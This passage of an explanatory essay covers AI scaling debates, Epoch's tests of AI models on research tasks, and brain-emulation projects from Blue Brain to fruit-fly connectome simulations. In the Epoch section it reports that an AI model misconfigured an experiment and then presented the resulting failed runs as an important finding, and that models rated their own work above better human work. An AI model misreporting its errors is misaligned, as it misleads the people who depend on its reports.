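In the trial run, the new design is worse than the old one, and a sensible researcher might abandon it. With 256 times the compute, the unchanged design is 16 times as efficient as the old one, and with 10,000 times the compute it is 625 times as efficient. The exponents in real scaling laws are much closer together, so real advantages grow more slowly.

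Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to the compute of leading models in 2023. They estimated that, at that scale, the transformer had made training 352 times as efficient and a better balance between parameters and training text had added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement they could explain, which totaled about 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed its gap with the transformer.

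If they are right, scale and ideas are not entirely separate choices. The transformer was an idea, but most of its value appeared only when developers could afford to train large versions. Without the transformer, the same spending would have achieved far less. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of new algorithms, less than it gained from better chips. Neither the transformer nor the better balance came from measurements of the brain, so people who want to reverse engineer the brain had not been counting on ideas of this kind.

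### The case against scaling

Chollet had long argued that making language models larger would not enable them to handle new problems. Their poor scores on his first test supported him until late 2024. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough but credited the new method, since more compute alone would not have got GPT-4 to the same result. This defends his original argument reasonably well. The defense is much weaker if he meant that the whole approach of training language models would fail, because reasoning models are language models with further training.

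His definition of intelligence also leaves room for doubt about ARC-AGI-3. Astra learned the games in fewer actions than most people, but it had already learned from far more text than anyone could read. A full test of Astra cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real life often lacks.

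Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and left in 2025, made a more basic objection. A language model writes one token at a time, and he argued that each token carries some chance of a mistake from which the answer can't recover, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If an average of one token in 10,000 were such a mistake, a 20,000-token answer would be right only 14% of the time. LeCun wants machines that learn an internal model of the world, largely from video, and use it to plan.

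His argument assumes that a model can't notice and correct a mistake. Reasoning models often do, and training on final answers rewards them for it, so longer solutions have generally made them more accurate. Astra's behaviour in the games also weakens the claim that language models can't plan with a model of their surroundings. It used its own shorthand to record the positions of objects and the rules that governed them, then worked out sequences of moves. In one set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. But the games were small worlds of symbols and grids, so they don't test LeCun's view that text is a poor way to learn about physical objects.

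Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had been a leading supporter of scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", though with bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He described a model that fixes one programming error by introducing another, then brings back the first when someone points out the second. He compared models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them, but may have a less promising career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

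The following year partly supports Sutskever, since training on rewards came out of research. He was too pessimistic if he expected existing methods to bring little further progress, although nobody knows how many new ideas went into the models of 2026. He also pointed out that researchers had developed the transformer with modest computers, and doubted that proving a new idea requires the largest ones. Gundlach's results suggest a problem with this view, because a design that helps only at scale may look useless in a small experiment.

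### Trying to automate a research group

Sutskever's contrast between contests and careers resembles what the research group Epoch AI found when it tested models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

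Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, on Epoch's marking scheme, where 100% means work that Epoch would accept from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this score is still a failure because a person has to find and fix the faults. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models.

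*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round that Epoch published in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

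This is good evidence that a model can solve famous problems and still be unable to do an ordinary research job alone, but weaker evidence that the limit is permanent. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks were partly selected for being ones that models can't yet do. A strict standard also hides partial progress, as all-or-nothing marking did in the dispute over emergent abilities, so models could start meeting it on several tasks within a short time.

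The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where success depended on judgement. We might expect this if training on checkable answers produced much of their recent improvement, though the test can't prove that it did. But models can also do poorly on tasks whose results are easy for a program to check, such as winning the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models won at most 20% of games at the hardest setting, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

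To extend the same training to open-ended work, developers need a way to reward good judgement. They could pay people to mark the work, but this is slow and expensive when training needs many thousands of attempts. Models would be much cheaper judges, but in Epoch's November test they rated their own output above better work by people.

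## Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and supercomputer simulations

The developers of Go programs and language models borrowed a few ideas from the brain and got the rest from training. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to use growing computing power to copy the brain directly. In 2005 he launched the Blue Brain Project, a collaboration with IBM. Four years later Markram (2009), in *A brain in a supercomputer*, told a conference audience that his mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He also announced that year that "we can do it in 10 years", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*

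### Building a piece of rat cortex

The project began with a much smaller target, 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, from the region that handles touch on the hind leg. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) describe the model in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue, but traced the branches of only 1,009. They sorted neurons into 55 types by shape, and into 207 when they also considered electrical behaviour. Then they filled the volume with about 31,000 model neurons, made by copying the traced ones with small variations.

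Nobody had measured which of these neurons connect to which. The 55 types allow 3,025 pairings of a sending type with a receiving type, and experimenters had studied only some of them, so the researchers used rules to fill the gaps. Their program marked a possible synapse wherever one model neuron's output fibre passed close to a branch of another. This produced far too many, so the program deleted synapses until their density along the fibres, and the number joining each connected pair, matched measurements from real tissue.

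The finished model had about 8 million connections and 37 million synapses. On average, each neuron sent signals to about 260 others, less than 1% of the neurons in the model. Its wiring was statistically similar to a rat's but didn't copy that of any particular rat.

The model behaved like living cortex in several respects, although nobody had adjusted its parameters to make it do so. When the researchers stimulated 60 input fibres to imitate the touch of a whisker, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, generally responded first. Another group had found the same pattern in live rats, though more neurons reduced their firing in the rats than in the model. The model also switched abruptly between synchronised and more independent firing when the researchers changed the calcium level around the cells, and new experiments on real tissue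 confirmed this prediction.

Markram and his co-authors also tested the effect of size by building circuits of between 10 and 1,000 minicolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of roughly 100 neurons. As the circuits grew, the switch happened at lower calcium levels, but the level stopped falling at about 300 minicolumns, the size of the original model. No new kind of activity appeared, even at 1,000. The researchers concluded that about 300 minicolumns is the smallest unit the cortex needs to process information. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which shows the size at which some firing patterns stop changing but not what a circuit of that size can do.

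The model could not learn, because it left out the changes in synapses that store memories. It also left out the chemicals that adjust activity across whole brain regions, and glia, the brain's other main class of cells. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* describes a later model from the project, which had 4.2 million neurons. The journal eLife's assessment praised the method but warned that its many assumptions could have compounding effects that would be difficult to untangle. As a simplified example, if a model makes a signal 10% too strong at each of ten stages, the signal ends up 2.6 times as strong as it should be.

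### The Human Brain Project

In October 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram in charge. He said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The project was supposed to get €1 billion. It eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

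Many neuroscientists had doubted the plan from the start, and in 2014 they opposed it openly. Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut most of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide, and eighteen laboratories left. In July, more than 150 scientists signed the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which criticised the project's narrow approach and its management. They asked the Commission to give the money to other neuroscience if a review could not fix these problems. They also threatened to boycott the partner projects that were meant to raise about half the budget.

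By September the letter had about 750 signatures. That month, *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) set out the scientific case against the plan. It argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless measurements constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. The project's simulations had no hypotheses to test, and nobody had a detailed map of the connections between neurons to guide them. Supporters pointed out that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles. This was a good answer, because geneticists can tell when a genome is complete, but nobody had said how to recognise a finished model of the brain.

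After mediation, the project's board replaced the three-person committee with a larger one and brought cognitive neuroscience back. The project's researchers focused more and more on shared tools and data. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain. By then, its researchers had produced an atlas covering about 200 brain regions and a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that included around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They had also built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start, and were testing them in a trial with 356 patients.

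The project's defenders judge it mainly by what other scientists can now do. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024), a review for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues praised EBRAINS, an online platform with more than 1,000 datasets and 160 compatible software tools. It had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, thought it defensible to gather data before settling on hypotheses, because the steps towards such a large goal were uncertain. Frégnac, who had stayed in the project, was less satisfied: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

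The defence is reasonable for the project as it was after 2015, since an atlas is useful even if nobody ever simulates a brain with it, but it doesn't support Markram's original forecast. Pipa and colleagues, whose verdict was strongly favourable, accepted that scientists still do not fully understand the human brain and that attempts to link its cells to behaviour are at an early stage.

### Two simulations judged by size

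Simulations on two Japanese supercomputers show how much machines had improved in the meantime. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes a network of 1.73 billion neurons, which RIKEN said was 1% of the brain's network. In 2025 an international team simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on K's successor, Fugaku.

| | K computer, 2013 | Fugaku, 2025 |
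|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.73 billion | Nearly 10 million |
| Synapses | 10.4 trillion | 26 billion |
| Machine time per simulated second | 40 minutes | Up to 32 seconds |
| Source of the wiring | Random | Mouse cell and connection data |

The older simulation had more than 170 times as many neurons. But the K team connected them at random and did not expect to learn anything new about the brain. They ran the simulation, which needed 82,944 processors and about a million gigabytes of memory, to test their software and the computer.

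The mouse simulation contains much more biology. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, it covers 86 connected regions. It draws on the institute's measurements of mouse cells and their connections, divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, and calculates the voltage in every one. This detail requires a lot of computing. At its top speed of 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, Fugaku could do about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 32 seconds, or 1.4 trillion for each neuron. Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the human brain is only about 10,000 operations per second for each neuron. If Carlsmith is right, imitating a cell's physics can take far more computing than performing the cell's function.

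Neither simulation perceived, remembered or decided anything. The K network had random connections and no task. The Fugaku team simulated a cortex at rest, without detailed sensory input. The model's synapses could not change with experience, so it could not have learned even with that input. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that adding these features properly would take far more data than anyone has. He thought Fugaku could hold a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but warned that a simulation can run successfully and still be inaccurate or incomplete.

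Speed would be a problem too. An animal learns over weeks or years. At 32 seconds per simulated second, Fugaku would need more than two and a half years to simulate a month of a mouse's life. The K computer would have needed six and a half years to simulate one day. Faster machines can solve this problem, but researchers would still have to find out how real synapses change.

### Testing neuroscience on a microchip

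*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain how a brain works if scientists had a perfect copy of one and could measure everything in it. The test used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood and that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three kinds of animal behaviour.

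Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording used the same approach, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were essential to just one game, so a careless researcher might have concluded that one was a "Donkey Kong transistor", specific to that game. These transistors actually do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, which that game happened to need.

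Other methods misled them in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as cells in the visual system respond to particular sights, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only by-products of its calculations. A statistical method for tracing influence between areas found some real links and missed others. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, they detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next, as any engineering student learns.

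A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain. Neurons have thousands of times as many inputs as transistors, work slowly and in parallel, and evolved without a plan. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that engineers know what a chip's modules are, whereas nobody knows whether the brain can be divided in the same way. If it can't, methods that fail to find a chip's modules might still suit a brain. Jonas and Kording accepted many of these differences but pointed out that most should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can measure or alter any part of it.

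Their test was also rather crude. They recorded only what happened while the games were starting up, and they admitted that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers later studied a small network that does repeat one operation, adding numbers, and worked out its method. The chip experiment is therefore strong evidence that complete data is not enough for understanding, but weaker evidence that better experiments would fail.

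The chip also shows that copying doesn't always require understanding. The enthusiasts' simulation ran the games because they had the exact wiring and knew how a transistor behaves. They would not have needed to know how the chip adds. Blue Brain had neither the exact wiring nor a complete account of how its neurons and synapses behave. Allen and Greaves had predicted that anyone trying to duplicate a brain would face the problem of not knowing enough about how its parts behave.

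### Guessed parameters and trained ones

Language models also start with random parameters, so randomness alone is not a flaw. GPT-3 had about a sixtieth as many parameters as the K simulation had synapses, and it produced nonsense until OpenAI used computing power to train it. The K team used its computing power to simulate a random network. A faster computer would have given the team the same result sooner or let it simulate a larger random network. Extra computing power improves a model only if a training signal or measurements of a real brain correct the model's parameters.

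Some brain modellers now train their models in a similar way to artificial networks. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) did this with a model of part of a mouse's visual cortex containing about 67,000 neurons, while keeping it consistent with measurements of real wiring, synapses and cells. Training took about ten hours on a single graphics chip. Training replaces many guesses with values tested against data, but different sets of parameters may fit the same recordings, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model works as the mouse's brain does.

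In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists now expect to emulate a human brain eventually, probably in a few decades. It cautioned that even with far more computing power, scientists might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and chemistry. For now, they are concentrating on smaller animals, including the fruit fly, whose brain they have already mapped.

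## The fruit fly brain, mapped and simulated

Blue Brain's researchers had to guess which of their model neurons were connected. For the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, scientists can now look up these connections in a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses between them. The fly is therefore the best test so far of how close an accurate wiring diagram brings researchers to a working copy of a brain. Its brain is only 0.04 cubic millimetres, yet flies court mates with songs, fight rivals and remember how earlier fights ended, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues describe in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

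### Making a connectome

To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead animal's brain, stain it with heavy metals to make the cells visible under an electron microscope, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, more than a thousand times thinner than a human hair. They photograph every slice. Each neuron appears in a slice only as a small outline, so software must work out which outlines in neighbouring slices belong to the same cell. One type of neural network starts from a single pixel and adds others until it has filled in the whole cell, as Januszewski and Jain explain in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Other software finds the synapses.

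The software makes mistakes. If it loses track of a thin branch, it may assign every synapse beyond that point to the wrong neuron, so people have to check the results. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) describes how fly laboratories, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers around the world shared this work for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. The checking took 33 person-years, but artificial neural networks still made the map practical. In a 2018 project, people had needed an average of 11.2 hours to trace each neuron, and at that rate the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 years of full-time work.

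### From 302 neurons to 166,700

The first connectome, published in 1986 after 15 years of work, was of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. The researchers' computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough, so they traced neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to piece the map together from parts of five worms.

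| | Worm, 1986 | Female fly brain, 2024 | Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | About 139,000 | About 166,700 |
| Synapses | About 5,000 | About 130 million | About 125 million |
| Animals | Parts of five | One | One |
| Work | 15 years from start to finish | 33 person-years of checking | 44 person-years |

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents the male map. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reported in June that a team led from Harvard and Princeton had mapped another adult fly's brain and cord. Comparisons between the sexes suggest that small wiring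 differences can matter a great deal. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ from the female version, but most of these are in regions that control decisions and behaviour.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the delay before it acts or how readily the receiving neuron fires, as Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Electron microscope images also show little of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have to infer whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, and they can't see the effects of neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act well beyond a single synapse. The map also shows the brain at only one moment, so researchers can't tell from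 it whether the fly was hungry or how its synapses would have changed as it learned.

The worm shows how serious these gaps are. Forty years after its 302 neurons were first mapped, nobody has a faithful working copy of them. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling, and a 2024 model with 136 detailed neurons steers towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Researchers have also stimulated neurons in live worms and recorded the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring suggested, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. The wiring also varies, and as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

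In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who co-wrote the emulation report, answers critics who cite the worm as proof that brain emulation can't work. He argues that worms are unusually hard to study, because a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and the best recordings cover only about half its neurons. This reasonably explains the slow progress, but it implies that the wiring alone was not enough.

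### A brain of identical neurons

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested how much the fly's wiring could explain with almost no other information. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the female brain and gave them all the same properties. Each model neuron has a voltage that rises when excitatory signals arrive and then leaks back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets.

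The strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, with a minus sign if the sending neuron is inhibitory. Shiu and his co-authors took the threshold and the timings from earlier research and fitted only the constant. They chose a value that made one feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar sensors fired 100 times a second. They did not train the model to produce any behaviour.

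Two equations describe what happens to a neuron with voltage *v*:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

Voltages are in thousandths of a volt (mV) and time *t* is in milliseconds. The resting voltage is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV, so the neuron fires if *v* rises by 7 mV. *g* is the input from other neurons. Each arriving spike raises *g* by 0.275 mV per synapse, and *g* then fades.

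Suppose neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. One spike from A raises *g* to 27.5 mV, far more than the 7 mV B's voltage must rise for B to fire. But the input fades within a few milliseconds, while the voltage responds about four times more slowly. Solving the equations shows that B's voltage rises by only 4.3 mV, to −47.7 mV, so B does not fire. If a second spike arrives 5 milliseconds after the first, the two effects add up and B fires about 3 milliseconds later. If the second spike arrives 20 milliseconds after the first, B's voltage reaches only −45.5 mV and B does not fire. A would need about 160 synapses to make B fire with a single spike.

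The model therefore responds to the timing of signals as well as to the number of synapses. It is unrealistic in that every neuron stays silent until stimulated. Many real neurons fire spontaneously, so inhibiting them changes what they do. In the model, inhibition has an effect only when a neuron is also receiving excitation.

### Testing the model on real flies

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar sensors made MN9 fire in every run, but when the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. The researchers had fitted a constant to make MN9 respond in the unshuffled model. This comparison is therefore somewhat biased toward the real wiring, and predictions about other neurons are a better test.

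Shiu and colleagues stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and noted whether MN9 fired. They then did the same in live flies, using genetic engineering to make the chosen neurons fire under red light.

| | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 types | 91 types |

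The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Only 14 of the types make a fly lift its proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct even though so few types have this effect.

The model also predicted, unexpectedly, that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop the response to strong sugar. Earlier research had linked these neurons to an attraction to slightly salty food. Real flies behaved as predicted when the researchers stimulated the neurons. Fewer flies extended their proboscis towards a weak sugar solution, but a strong one still worked. The researchers also silenced neurons to test the model's predictions about the response to water. The model was right about five of the six neurons it had identified as necessary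 and four of the five it had identified as unnecessary.

The grooming test shows why a simulation can be more useful than reading the map directly. Flies brush their antennae when touch sensors there detect a disturbance. Two groups of these sensors connect directly to the same relay neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in a fly.

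Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were right, or 84% without the 106 types in the table. The failures mostly involved features that the model left out. For example, the model was wrong about a neuron called Usnea, which appears to communicate through neuropeptides. The results also depended on chemistry that a wiring diagram does not show. The researchers had assumed that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits neurons. When they assumed that it excites them instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

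These are good results for a model with one fitted number, but they cover a small part of what a fly's brain does. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Shiu and his co-authors knew a brain in far more detail than the developers of any language model do, and that knowledge let them model a few reflexes well.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now leads engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off dust and then eating. The company's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious than the word "uploaded".

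Eon combined Shiu's brain model with an existing simulation of a fly's body, which has 87 joints. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It calculates the brain's response, moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and sends the new sensory input back to the brain. Eon acknowledges that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

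A real fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, which run down into the nerve cord. Eon used only a few. Two of them steer, another sets the forward speed, and others start grooming. A motor neuron, MN9, starts feeding. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. Separate controllers, already trained to walk by imitating real flies, then move the legs. Eon compares its chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which are enough to predict roughly where the car will go without simulating the engine.

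The brain model therefore helps determine when the fly turns, stops or eats, but it does not generate the leg movements for walking. Those lifelike movements are probably the most persuasive part of the video, but they are not evidence that the brain model is accurate. Eon also added a model of the fly's visual system, but described its signals as "decorative" because they had little effect on behaviour. The simulation largely lacks hunger and other internal states, as well as learning, so the virtual fly can't remember where it found food.

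The links from taste to feeding and from touch to grooming have better support, because Shiu and colleagues had tested them in 2024. But Eon did not show that its complete virtual fly needed a fly's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the same body in this way might also produce a walking fly (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Shiu partly agreed, saying that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it an embodied model.

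### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which the journal *eLife* published with reviews in August, describes a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons connected to a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

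The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its joints. These signals went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations. An artificial neural network, called the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. Reinforcement learning trained the decoder by rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The connections between the worm's neurons never changed. The fly walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between its legs.

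A simplified example shows how a decoder can do this. Suppose the activity of two neurons rises and falls with each step, one following sin θ and the other cos θ, as θ goes from 0° to 360°. A leg that should move ahead of this rhythm by an angle φ needs the signal sin(θ + φ). This equals cos φ × sin θ + sin φ × cos θ, by the same identity that the small adding network used, so the decoder has to learn only two weights for each leg, cos φ and sin φ. The weights are −1 and 0 for a leg half a step ahead, and −0.5 and 0.87 for a leg a third of a step ahead. Two such neurons can therefore time the movements of all six legs, whether the neurons come from a fly, a worm or a random network. In the sphinx, the worm's neurons followed the rhythm of walking because the sensors in the fly's legs were driving them.

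If a trained network can make up for the wrong brain, convincing behaviour such as good walking is weak evidence of a faithful copy. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish a simulation, which only has to match what a system does, from an emulation, which must do it through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent one.

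The problem soon became common. After the male map came out in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said the fly had overlearned one piece of music, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

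### The reviewers' reservations

The *eLife* assessment called the sphinx study valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the reviewers thought it needed more work. Brunton and her co-authors had written that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's, but they hadn't tested one. A reviewer asked them to test a random network and a version of the worm's network with its connections shuffled.

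The reviewers also doubted that the model was as meaningless as its creators claimed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. A worm's connectome might help much less with a task such as navigating by sight. One reviewer raised the harder problem of how anyone could have told from the results if the sphinx had contained a poor model of a fly's brain, rather than a brain everyone knew in advance was wrong.

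These objections leave open how much the worm's wiring contributed, but they do not weaken the main argument, which needs only one example of realistic behaviour from a plainly wrong brain. The reviewers also thought the warning should apply to any model with many trained parameters, however much biology it contains.

### Using connectomes carefully

Brunton and colleagues see a use for connectome models, but they want modellers to connect the simulated brain to the body's real muscles and senses, and to make predictions that biologists can test. Shiu's 2024 model already made such predictions. A trained decoder can produce good walking with any simulated brain, so good walking is no reason to expect the right change in behaviour when someone silences a particular neuron. Correct predictions about individual neurons are therefore much stronger evidence than a lifelike video.

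The new maps of the nerve cord should help modellers connect the brain to the body. Eon had to choose the links between the brain and the motor neurons by hand, but modellers can now trace that wiring. Researchers have not yet worked out what all the thousands of sensory and motor neurons connect to in the body.

Some missing information can come from experiments on living flies. In 2024, Pospisil and colleagues proposed measuring how strongly neurons affect one another by stimulating some and recording others. The fly's 140,000 neurons have about 20 billion possible effects on one another, far too many to test. But the connectome shows that only about 0.01% of pairs connect directly, which leaves about two million to measure. Training can fill other gaps, as it did in the model of a mouse's visual cortex. Lappalainen and colleagues modeled part of the fly's visual system, keeping the wiring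 the same as the fly's and training the model to detect motion to set its neurons' unknown properties. The model could then predict how real neurons respond.

### What a mouse or human brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. With present methods, the costs may be even higher, since mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one. To meet them, the cost would have to fall to about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.20 per human neuron.

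Schons is more optimistic about the mouse. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that checking the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project could take 17 years. Schons thinks new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. One swells the tissue to twenty times its size so that researchers can use light microscopes. Another gives each neuron its own colour, and better software reduces the checking. Checking made up more than 95% of Wellcome's estimate, so a large saving is plausible. But by 2025 the largest piece of mouse brain anyone had densely reconstructed was a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole.

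| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Storage for detailed images, in terabytes | 80 | 0.5 to 1 million | 1 to 2.8 billion |
| Graphics chips to simulate very simple neurons | 1 | About 20 | About 20,000 |
| Measurements per second to record every neuron at 200 a second | 28 million | 14 billion | 17 trillion |

The lower storage figures for the mouse and human come from the web edition of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), and the higher ones from the full version.

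According to the report, the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Developers of the largest AI models already use more chips than the table gives for simulating a human brain, although moving data between the chips would slow the simulation down. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. The worm is even better evidence that hardware isn't the main obstacle, because a home computer can easily simulate its 302 neurons and there is still no faithful copy.

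Recording the activity of a whole brain is much harder than simulating one. Microscopes can follow about a million mouse neurons at once, measuring each about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second in total. Recording the whole mouse brain at the rate in the table would take 700 times as many, and a human brain 860,000 times as many. Researchers can spend years photographing a preserved brain, but they have to record a living one while it works, without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that scientists will have to infer much of what mammalian neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

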